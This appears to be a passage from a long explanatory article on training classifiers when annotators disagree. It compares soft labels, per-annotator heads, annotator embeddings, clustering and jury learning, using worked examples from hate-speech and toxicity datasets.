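| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

With the gold label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), equals zero, so the best prediction equals the share.

Even at that point the loss is 0.673, because no prediction can match both "acceptable" and "hateful" votes. That 0.673 is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how divided they are. Subtracting it from the cross-entropy leaves the KL divergence, which is zero when the prediction equals the vote shares. As Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, the two losses differ only by the entropy, which is constant, so a model learns the same thing from either.

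### Training on every vote separately

A developer can reach the same result without calculating any shares. Suppose the training data contains the joke five times, three times with the label "acceptable" and twice with "hateful". If one shared model learns from all five copies, its average loss is:

(−3 log q − 2 log(1 − q)) / 5 = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is the soft-label loss. The model isn't told who cast each vote, so it must give the same output for the same text every time, and 0.6 is again its best prediction. Storing separate labels therefore doesn't change a shared model's target unless the model is also told which annotator gave each label. However, items with more votes carry more weight unless the developer averages the loss within each item.

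In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved the same equivalence for a method that randomly draws one vote per item on each pass through the training data. Its loss equals the soft-label loss on average, but the individual training steps are noisier, especially for items that divide annotators. The method depends on new draws because a vote kept for many passes works much like a single gold label. In their test on photographs, the cross-entropy against the annotators' vote shares was 0.503 with a new draw on every pass and 0.669 when each draw was kept for 50 passes.

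### A cut at one half brings back the majority vote

Suppose a soft-label model outputs the exact share of annotators who called each post hateful. If a moderation system removes posts that score above 0.5, the joke stays up at 0.4, and so does every other post that most annotators accepted. With this cutoff, the system makes the same decisions as it would with a majority vote, and the minority has no more influence.

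The shares make a difference only if someone uses them differently from majority labels. For example, a platform could send every post with a share above 0.25 to a human moderator. A moderator would then review all 20 jokes in the earlier ten-annotator example, which 30% of annotators called hateful. The votes don't determine how many objections should be enough, so somebody still has to decide.

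Accuracy tests have the same limitation. Frenda and colleagues note that researchers who train models on disagreement typically still test them on aggregated labels. On the joke, such a test marks a model as correct whether it outputs 0.51 or 0.99 for "acceptable", so it can't show whether the model learned how divided people were.

Keeping the vote shares also does not guarantee fairer treatment of different groups. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compared majority-vote training with a range of methods that preserve disagreement. Those methods improved fairness in certain configurations without separate steps to remove bias.

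### Two firm camps or five undecided people

The joke's soft label of 0.6 could come from three people who firmly accept the joke and two who firmly reject it, or from five undecided people who would each call it acceptable 60% of the time. The undecided panel won't always split three to two, but a model trained on many panels of either kind will learn 0.6.

Asking everyone again would reveal the difference, because nobody in the firm panel would change their label, while each undecided person would change theirs with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

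Researchers can look for camps directly if they still have the individual votes. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, describe a polarization index that compares agreement within groups of annotators to agreement between them. The index is high when each group strongly agrees on a different label. Calculating it requires knowing who cast which vote, which a soft label doesn't record. Soft labels therefore also hide patterns across items. For the 20 ethnic jokes, they would show 30% "hateful" each time, but not that the same three people objected to all of them.

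Letting annotators say that they are unsure helps only if the project records those answers separately. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed people images of digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. If one annotator is certain that an image shows a 1 and another is certain that it shows a 7, their answers average to a soft label of half 1 and half 7. Two annotators who are both unsure between 1 and 7 produce the same soft label. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they also recorded the proportion of annotators who were unsure about each image, which the soft labels alone don't show.

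### How precise is a share?

With five annotators, the share who choose a label can take only six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a contest on learning from disagreement, points out that an odd number of annotators can never split evenly between two labels.

Chance causes a larger error. Suppose 30% of a population finds a comment hateful. The standard error, the typical distance between a panel's share and the true one, is:

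√(0.3 × 0.7 / 5) ≈ 0.20

| "Hateful" votes out of five | Share in the soft label | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 60% | 13% |
| 4 or 5 | 80% or 100% | 3% |

About one panel in six would record no objection at all. Bringing the standard error down to 5 points would take 84 annotators.

These errors matter less in training than in testing. A model that learns from thousands of similar comments can average them out, because some panels overstate the objections and others understate them. A test compares the model's output for each comment with the votes of one panel. If the true share is 30%, a model that correctly predicts 0.3 will never match a five-person panel exactly, and it will look badly wrong when the panel records 0% or 60%.

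Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* with ratings of how closely one sentence paraphrased another. Only four annotators rated each pair on an 11-point scale, so at least seven points had a share of zero, though some people outside the panel might well have chosen them. The researchers warn that comparing a model's predictions strictly with these shares may penalize it for predicting a smoother and more plausible spread of opinion.

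Projects with few annotators can try to get more information from each. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels from a small group of annotators using their stated confidence. Pavlovic and colleagues preferred a plain "unsure" option, because cognitive science research shows that people are poor at putting numbers on their own confidence. Neither approach shows what people other than the annotators think.

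### Do soft labels make models more accurate?

Soft labels can improve accuracy even though a perfect soft-label model would only reproduce the majority vote. Real models are imperfect, and soft labels mark which examples are less reliable. If a five-person panel happens to vote three to two against the view of the wider population, a gold label gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, while a soft label gives it 0.6.

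Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) provided influential early evidence for soft labels in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked people to sort 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, such as "cat", "deer" or "truck", and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph. Training on soft labels instead of the original labels raised average accuracy across eight types of neural network from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder test in which gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses. Labels drawn at random from the votes did about as well as soft labels, as expected from the equivalence described above.

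These gains are small, and part of them could come from correcting wrong original labels. Asking 51 people about an image can reveal such errors, and fixing them would help a model even if it learned only from the new majority label. Pavlovic and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of soft labels. They collected about six new annotations per image for ordinary handwritten digits and for deliberately ambiguous, computer-generated ones, then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the soft labels.

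On ordinary digits that divided the annotators, switching from the original label to the new majority label changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points. Switching from the majority label to soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 points, though the gain was not statistically significant for the simplest network. Relabeling mattered more on ambiguous digits, where the new majority label differed from the original for about a third of the images. Where the annotators were unanimous, correcting the label added 9 to 15 points and soft labels added another 4 to 7. Soft labels therefore improved accuracy beyond what relabeling achieved, but a study that compares them only with the original labels can greatly overstate their benefit. The researchers caution that results for digits may not carry over to language.

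In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two language tasks to predict both the gold label and the soft label, adding the two losses. The tasks were identifying parts of speech in tweets and deciding whether a proposed stem belonged to a word. With three versions of the soft-label loss, accuracy on parts of speech rose from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, but on a separate test set the improvement was smaller and, for one version, not significant. Accuracy on stems rose from 73.6% to between 75.3% and 77.1%, but two of the three versions lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The paper's conclusion that the method always significantly improves performance is therefore too strong.

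More recent results are mixed as well. Singh and colleagues compared majority labels with soft labels on three kinds of material, using small classifiers on top of existing models:

| Material | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority / soft | KL divergence from the shares, majority / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences between sentences | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
| Politeness of texts | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |
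| Photographs, selected to include hard cases | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |

Soft labels significantly improved accuracy on only one of the three tasks, sentence inference. On all three, they brought the models' predictions closer to the share of annotators who chose each label. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its figures give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. On politeness, the task closest to a value judgment, soft labels helped the model predict how annotators were divided but did not significantly improve its predictions of the majority label.

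In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), the single-label model had a slightly higher F1 score than the soft-label model (0.616 versus 0.607), but the soft-label model again came closer to the share of annotators who chose each label. The paper notes that F1 depends on where researchers set the cutoff for a positive answer.

The broadest comparison is more favorable to soft labels, partly because it also scores models on how well they predict the vote shares. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 training methods on six datasets with two language models. Two of the simplest methods, soft labels and separate copies of each item for each vote, gave the best results in most cases, beating more complicated methods, including several that trained models directly on the evaluation scores.

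Soft labels and randomly drawn votes have the same target, but they may not work equally well with few votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found no significant difference between them with all the votes for each photograph. With only five votes per image, the cross-entropy against the shares from all the votes (lower is better) was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.556 to 0.565 for three methods that presented votes one at a time. Presenting single votes adds noise, which may keep a model from fitting an imprecise share too closely. But each result averages only five training runs, and soft labels scored worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance plays a considerable part.

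Ordinary cross-entropy is also weak on rating scales because it ignores the order of the points. If every annotator rates a reply 5 out of 6 for sarcasm, two models that give 5 the same probability get the same loss, even if one puts the rest on 6 and the other puts it on 1. Label distribution learning, which developed separately in computer vision and machine learning, offers losses that take distance into account. Ignatev and colleagues used one that adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares at or below each point. In the sarcasm example, putting all the probability on 6 gives a loss of 1, while putting it all on 1 gives a loss of 4. On sarcasm ratings, a model trained this way nearly matched the team's best results from prompting large language models. It did clearly worse on the paraphrase ratings with only four annotators per pair.

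### Why calibration against the majority misleads

Researchers often credit soft labels with better calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. But an answer normally counts as correct only if it matches the majority label.

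Suppose 60% of people find each of 100 jokes acceptable, and a model predicts exactly 0.6 for all of them. Measured against the majority labels, its accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%. Its calibration error is therefore 40 points, even though its predictions match the split in opinion exactly. To reduce the error to zero without losing accuracy, it would have to predict 1.0 for every joke, which would mean that everyone finds them acceptable.

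Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem with inferences between sentences that 100 people had labeled. A hypothetical classifier that always output the exact share of people who chose each label had a calibration error of 0.25. The language model RoBERTa had a lower error, 0.14, even though its predictions were far from those shares. The items came from a collection chosen for borderline agreement, so the distortion would be smaller where most people agree.

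Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the confidence of every prediction with a single setting, cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its predictions and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who looked only at calibration error would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. The correction left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the shares almost perfectly.

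Baan and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions, item by item, with the share of people who chose each label. Pavlovic and colleagues did this for the digits. On ordinary digits that people disagreed about, the KL divergence between their strongest network's predictions and the human shares was 1.66 after training on the new majority labels and 0.67 after training on soft labels. On digits with unanimous labels, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same divergence. Soft-label training minimizes this divergence, so some advantage is expected, but the network was tested on images it had not trained on.

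The comparison is meaningful only with enough votes per item. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each sentence pair and used the label shares among those 20 as predictions, to see how close a good predictor could realistically come to the shares among all 100. These predictions came much closer than RoBERTa's, with or without temperature scaling. The test somewhat favors the human predictions because the 20 votes were among the 100 used to score them.

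## What changes when a model learns each annotator separately?

A per-annotator model, unlike one trained on soft labels, learns from each person's labels and predicts how that person would label something new. For another ethnic joke, it could predict "hateful" for the three strict annotators in the earlier example and "acceptable" for the other seven. If the system has to act, though, the developer still needs a rule for combining those ten predictions into one decision.

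### One output for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* describes a commonly used design. The model uses one encoder for all annotators, a language model called BERT, which converts each post into a list of 768 numbers. It also has a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator, which converts those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. During training, a label from annotator 4 adjusts head 4 and the shared encoder but none of the other heads. Head 4 therefore learns only annotator 4's standard, while the encoder learns from everyone's labels.

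The researchers tested the design on the hate speech data that Prabhakaran and colleagues also used, which 18 annotators had labeled. They compared the design with one model trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate models. Where they needed a single label, they took a majority vote over the 18 predictions.

| Model | F1 against the majority label | F1 against annotators' own labels | Training time (minutes) |
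|---|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder with 18 heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The separate models probably did poorly because some annotators had labeled too few posts to train a whole model. Sharing the encoder fixed this and added little training time.

Training on individual labels improves predictions of the majority label, possibly because one person labels more consistently than a changing panel does. *Dealing with Disagreements* offers this as an explanation that needs further study. Only some of the 18 people labeled each post, so the majority depended on who was on the panel. Suppose a project draws three of the ten annotators in the earlier example for each ethnic joke. The strict annotators will outnumber the others on 22 of the 120 possible panels, so about 18% of the jokes will get the gold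 label "hateful" and the rest "acceptable", although nobody's standard has changed. A model trained on gold labels has to learn from that inconsistency, whereas each head learns from one person, who may be quite consistent.

The results were weaker on the emotion data, which had 82 annotators. The heads beat the majority-label model on only two of the six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and on average they marked fear in only 1.6% of texts, so someone with 100 labels would have marked it once or twice. Some heads had no positive examples to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four emotions, but the two models' score ranges still largely overlapped.

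The heads also indicate which posts will divide people. On the hate speech data, the variance across their predictions tracked real disagreement better than the majority-label model's confidence did. A model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well as the heads, but the heads are more useful when a developer wants to know which annotators would disagree.

### Annotators as lists of numbers

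A dataset with 8,000 annotators would need 8,000 heads, many of them trained on very little data. A more compact design uses one network for everyone and gives it a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the annotator. Xu and Jurgens write the prediction as p(y | h, e), the probability of label y given the numbers h for the text and e for the annotator. The prediction for the same text can change when e changes.

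*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) learns a vector for each annotator along with the rest of the model. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) adds a second vector, calculated from the person's other labels. Each possible label has its own vector, and the annotator's second vector is the average of the vectors for the labels they gave. For someone who called 40 of 100 other comments hateful and the rest acceptable, it would be 0.4 times the "hateful" vector plus 0.6 times the "acceptable" one. This average reflects how strict a person is overall, but it can't distinguish someone who is strict about ethnic jokes from someone who is equally strict about swearing. The model has to learn that difference through the first vector.

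Simple versions seem to work well. In a comparison on seven datasets, *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) found that two of them outperformed separate heads. The improvement depended much more on the number of labels per annotator than on any other dataset property.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a model that describes each annotator by demographic traits and learns how much weight to give each trait. Its training loss also includes a penalty when the predicted labels for an item vary more or less than the real ones. Suppose three of ten annotators call a joke hateful and the other seven call it acceptable. A model that predicts "acceptable" for all ten is right about seven of them, but its predictions have no variance, while the real labels have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. DiADEM's loss would penalize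 that difference.

On the DICES ratings of chatbot safety, DiADEM's predicted disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the real disagreement, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation between conversations. Race and age received the largest weights on both DICES and a dataset about political offense. These weights show which traits the model relied on, but they don't establish that those traits caused people to disagree. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model can also use a rare combination of traits to recognize an individual annotator.

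### Clusters of like-minded annotators

*Dealing with Disagreements* suggested grouping annotators who label alike and giving each group one head. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Majority Voting* on sentiment, emotion and hate speech data in 18 languages. For each pair of annotators, they calculated agreement on the items both had labeled, usually with Cohen's kappa, and used 1 minus that figure as the distance between the two. They then sorted the annotators into three or five groups with a standard clustering program and used each group's majority label as its training label.

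In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, 11 people labeled posts for sentiment, but one supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Grouping the annotators into three clusters gave the smallest cluster 1,266 training labels, so no head had to learn from just one person's few labels.

In 25 of the study's 40 datasets, the same three to five people labeled every item. Each person counted as a separate cluster, so only the other 15 datasets test the grouping. A model with one head per cluster scored higher than a model with one head per annotator on 11 of those 15, and higher than a model trained on majority labels on all 15.

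Some of those majority-label models, however, had learned almost nothing. About 55% of the Nigerian Pidgin labels were "negative", so a model that always predicted "negative" would get an F1 score of about 71 out of 100 on that label and zero on the other two, for an average of 23.7. The majority-label model scored 23.5. On the Mozambican Portuguese data, always predicting "neutral" would score 26.5, the same as the majority-label model. On the English hate speech data, always predicting "not hateful" would score 47.5, and the majority-label model scored 47.4. Clustering gained between 26 and 39 points on these three datasets and between 0.3 and 20 points on the other 12. But majority labels can train a working model, since the majority-label model in *Dealing with Disagreements* found 69% of the hateful posts in the same English data.

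Clustering also discards some dissent. If a cluster contains two strict annotators and one lenient one, the strict annotators outvote the lenient one whenever the two sides disagree. Belay and colleagues then take a majority vote across the clusters, in which a cluster of three people counts as much as a cluster of five, so small clusters have more influence than they would in a vote of individuals. There may be good reasons for this weighting, but here it results from the software, not from a decision about who deserves more weight.

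### New annotators and private data

A model has no head or vector for someone who joins the project after training, and it needs enough of that person's labels to learn one. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained a small add-on for each of four regular annotators in two datasets, using hundreds of labels per person. It acknowledges that newcomers with few labels remain a problem and that each added annotator requires more storage. According to *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), earlier research on emotion in speech reduced the work by keeping the main model fixed and training only the newcomer's vector.

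Demographic traits are another possible starting point, though they predict individuals weakly. Cai and Zafarani (2026) found in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* that they are useful mainly on contested comments. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues tested filling gaps in the data with labels from a language model role-playing people from sparsely represented groups. These labels may increase the amount of data, but they don't come from members of those groups.

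Learning from each annotator also requires linking all of that person's labels. Even without a name, a long record of what someone finds hateful can reveal a lot about their politics or religion. *Dealing with Disagreements* recommends releasing individual labels only if they are anonymized and with appropriate consent.

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes a model that avoids individual records by using only the annotator's group and the group that a post is about. The model has one head for each annotator group and one for each target group, and it adds their outputs. With four groups on each side, it needs eight heads instead of one for each of the 16 combinations. The developer then sets how much each annotator group's predicted judgment counts. In the paper's tests, the targeted group's own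 members got all the weight.

On a hate speech dataset, the model's average F1 score across groups was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the annotator's group as extra text. Training on every label within a group, instead of the group's majority label, raised the score only from 0.64 to 0.65. Modeling groups is less intrusive than keeping a record of each annotator, but it still uses sensitive information. The model also makes the same prediction for every member of a group, so it could not distinguish the strict annotators from the lenient ones if all ten belonged to the same group.

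### A test on disputed hate speech

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three ways of training BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The first model learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labeled at least 50 training posts, and the researchers averaged the heads' probabilities to get its prediction.

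Annotators disagreed about 950 of the 1,892 test posts. In 405 of those (42.6%), all three annotators chose either "hateful" or "offensive" but did not agree on which. The researchers call these boundary cases.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | 106 heads, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
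| Accuracy on boundary cases | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labeled "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on boundary cases. The averaged heads were the most accurate on unanimous posts and the least accurate on disputed ones. However, they were also the least confident when wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method does not solve the problem and that projects should change how they collect labels. They suggest a graded scale of harm, human review of contested posts, and annotators from the communities the posts target. They add that these annotators would need fair pay, content warnings and mental health support, because the work exposes them to abuse of their own communities.

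They also checked whether the boundary disputes could come from careless reading. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, so for each pair they divided the number of words both annotators had highlighted by the number either had. If one person marks four words and another marks three of those plus one more, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Among pairs who chose different labels on boundary cases, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3 and 58.2% were above 0.5. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, and the two did not differ significantly.

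This is good evidence that most of these annotators noticed the same words. It doesn't show that their values differed, because people unsure where the guidelines separate "offensive" from "hateful" would also highlight the same slur and choose different labels. The researchers acknowledge that they can't determine the cause from three labels per post.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the study scored every model against the majority label. Suppose 60% of people would call a post offensive and 40% would call it hateful. A random panel of three would have a majority for "offensive" only 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). Panels would split two-to-one for "offensive" 43.2% of the time and against it 28.8% of the time, so "offensive" would win only 60% of split panels. A model that always predicted the label most people preferred would therefore score just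 0.60 on such posts when the panel split.

The first two models scored about 0.58 on disputed posts. Some of these posts probably divide people less evenly than 60 to 40, so there may be room for improvement, but we can't tell from the study how much. We should expect even an excellent model to score lower on disputed posts than on unanimous ones.

Averaging the heads also combines the annotators again, much as a vote does. Suppose three strict heads each give the joke a 90% probability of being hateful and seven lenient heads each give it 10%. The average is 34%, so the majority's answer, "acceptable", prevails again. The model's confidence in that answer is only 66%, although each head was 90% confident in its own. Part of the drop in confidence from 0.710 to 0.495 may come from this averaging.

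Muhumuza and colleagues recognize that averaging can hide minority predictions, although they wrongly attribute averaging to *Dealing with Disagreements*, which takes a majority vote of the heads. The HateXplain results show that averaging 106 heads doesn't help predict the majority label on disputed posts, but not whether the heads had learned what each annotator thought. A fairer test would compare each head with its own annotator's labels, as a 2025 shared task on disagreement did for individual predictions.

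### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers state openly whose predicted judgments should count. Its dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people rated for toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings, and most annotators rated about 20 comments. The annotators also reported their gender, race, politics and other traits.

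The model borrows from recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film from their other ratings and those of similar people. It combines numbers for the comment, the individual annotator and the annotator's groups. The group numbers help when a person has rated only a few comments, and the individual numbers let the model learn how that person differs from the rest of the group. A decision then takes five steps:

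1. The developer divides the jury's seats, usually 12, among people with chosen traits.
2. The program fills the seats by drawing annotators with those traits at random.
3. The model predicts how each juror would rate the comment.
4. The program averages the 12 predicted ratings.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages. A median of 1 or more counts as toxic.

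The seats can also depend on the comment. A developer might fix six and fill the other six with members of whichever group the comment mentions.

Suppose a platform uses a jury of 12 to rate a joke about an ethnic group. It gives three seats to members of that group, five to women outside it and four to men outside it. The table uses the average predicted rating for each kind of juror.

| Jurors | Predicted rating | Original seats | One seat moved | Two seats moved |
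|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the ethnic group | 2.0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Other women | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Other men | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Jury's average** | | **0.81** | **0.95** | **1.08** |
| **Verdict** | | not toxic | not toxic | toxic |

The original average is (3 × 2.0 + 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.81, so the joke stays up. Gordon and colleagues also have the program search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, measured by squaring the change in each group's seats and adding the results. Moving a single seat isn't enough here, but moving two to the ethnic group is. Taking one from the women and one from the men gives 2² + 1² + 1² = 6, while taking both from the men gives 2² + 2² = 8, so the program selects the first option. Seeing that two seats would change the outcome tells a developer that the verdict depends heavily on the choice of jury.

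Members of the same group don't all give the same rating, so the program draws many juries. Suppose it draws only five, with averages of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. The median is 0.8, so the program labels the joke not toxic, but it also reports that one jury in five would have decided otherwise. If a bad prediction raised the last average to 3.0, the median would still be 0.8, but the mean would rise from 0.82 to 1.2, and a verdict based on the mean would change to toxic.

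Averaging the ratings within a jury also takes into account how strongly each juror feels. If three jurors rate the joke 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is 1.0 and the joke counts as toxic. In a majority vote, the same three jurors would lose nine to three. Jury learning can use either rule, so the choice of rule also affects how much influence a minority has.

### What the juries changed

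The researchers tested the jury model on 24,545 individual ratings of 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training. A standard model, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90 points on average. The jury model was off by 0.81 with group information only and by 0.61 with individual information too, so most of the gain came from the individual information. The standard model did especially badly for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which the jury model reduced to 0.65.

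Some of this gain may have little to do with what people object to. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset that made individual predictions far more accurate by adding just one fixed correction per annotator. This correction captures how high or low someone's ratings tend to be, which still matters when the cutoff is 1.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators from platforms such as Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary social network. They analyzed 16 of the juries, leaving out two because the moderators had used the category "Other" to mean anyone. In the original data, 74% of annotators were White. The moderators gave non-White jurors about three-quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share of the data, and gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. For jurors drawn to match these choices, the jury model's average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05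 for the standard model.

The moderators' juries reached a different verdict from the standard model on about 14% of comments. Annotators had disagreed more about these comments than about the rest (46.4% of pairs compared with 37.2%), as one would expect if the jury matters most in close cases. But the comparison changed both the people on the jury and the model that made the predictions. On 550 comments with ten ratings each, the jury model predicted the average rating more accurately than the standard one (an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41), with the same mix of annotators. So some verdicts would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original data. Running the jury model with such a jury would show how many changes came from the moderators' choices.

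### Objections to predicted juries

Whoever chooses the jurors can decide the outcome. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could leave out an affected group or choose racist jurors, by accident or on purpose. They reply that ordinary training also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, and that nobody has to defend its composition. They want companies to publish their juries, let outsiders try different ones, and allow affected people to challenge the selection, much as lawyers in the United States can challenge the removal of a juror on improper grounds. They also insist that the company, not the jury, remains responsible for the decision.

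This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a majority vote is neutral. But it doesn't give affected people any power, because a company can publish its jury and ignore every complaint. The moderators in the study were also choosing for other people, and 12 of the 18 were White. The survey let them define seats only by race, gender and politics, so we can't tell from their choices which traits they would otherwise have considered most important.

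The model predicts jurors' votes without consulting them. Someone who rated 20 comments for a small fee may have their predicted opinion counted on millions of others, including comments on subjects they never rated. They can't withdraw or explain these votes, or hear another juror's argument. In the study by Schaekermann and colleagues, discussion corrected some mistakes that people had repeated when they only reconsidered their labels, so leaving out discussion can leave such mistakes uncorrected.

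Gordon and colleagues reply that they borrow only two features of real juries, a group of voters and a way of selecting them, and not deliberation. On privacy, they call the balance between jurors' rights and public accountability an open question. They suggest telling annotators that others might recover their personal details from the model, and using techniques that make this harder. They also recommend checking accuracy separately for each group, with the participation of affected people. These measures would help protect annotators and catch bad predictions, but someone who agrees to the release of their labels hasn't necessarily agreed to have a model predict their vote on every future comment. A project could ask for both kinds of consent when it recruits people.

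The last objection is that reserving seats by race or gender treats each group as if it had one opinion. Gordon and colleagues answer that they predict individuals, draw different members for each jury, and show developers how widely a group's members differ. The program also rejects a combination of traits if too few people in the data have it. The drop in error from 0.81 to 0.61 supports their answer, because a model that treated groups as uniform could not have achieved it. Gordon and colleagues concede that reducing 100 juries to one median can still hide the variation.

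Seats defined by demographic traits can also miss dissenters outside the small group, such as the 24 members of the large group who found the joke hateful in the earlier example. A developer could seat some of them as individuals, which jury learning allows, or reserve seats for people who label similarly. Gordon and colleagues suggest looking for such groups automatically. The clusters that Belay and colleagues use could be a starting point, provided the developer decides openly how many seats each cluster gets.

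## What have the shared tasks on learning from disagreement shown?

A shared task is a contest in which the organizers give every team the same data and score all entries the same way. Since 2021, Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) has been a series of such contests for models that learn from annotators who disagree. Its organizers needed more than agreement with the gold labels to score entries, because that measure makes a classifier look better than many people would find it.

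### Why gold labels flatter a classifier

If seven of ten annotators find a joke acceptable and three find it hateful, a classifier that answers "acceptable" gets full credit against the gold label, even though three annotators disagree with that answer. No classifier that gives a single answer can match the judgments of more than seven of the ten annotators.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated this limit for several datasets in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. To count stable disagreement and exclude occasional slips, they defined a person's primary label as the one that person would choose most often if asked about the same item many times.

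Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability p. As in the calculation for the Arabic comments, people should then contradict themselves at a rate of r = 2p(1 − p), so researchers can work back from r:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Google's Jigsaw unit had collected toxicity labels for 1.8 million comments, including about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. The method then corrects the share s of annotators who chose each label. For a yes-or-no question, the correction is:

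corrected share = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

If six of ten annotators called a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. When a minority's share is smaller than p (here 0.176), the method counts it all as slips and treats the comment as unanimous. A program then draws about ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and scores the classifier against all of them.

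The researchers reported the toxicity results as ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best published model had scored 0.95 against the gold labels. Against the corrected individual labels, even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored only 0.73. The paper's summary presents these figures as a single drop, but they belong to different classifiers. The comparison still isn't misleading, because a real model that the researchers tested both ways fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

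The hypothetical classifier would also catch only 49% of the individual "toxic" judgments. In other words, the majority had outvoted about half of them.

The majority's answer matched the corrected labels more often on questions with clearer answers. It matched 99.7% of labels for the meaning of a word in a sentence and 91.1% for what a photograph showed, but only 79.5% for adult content and 62.6% for the credibility of articles.

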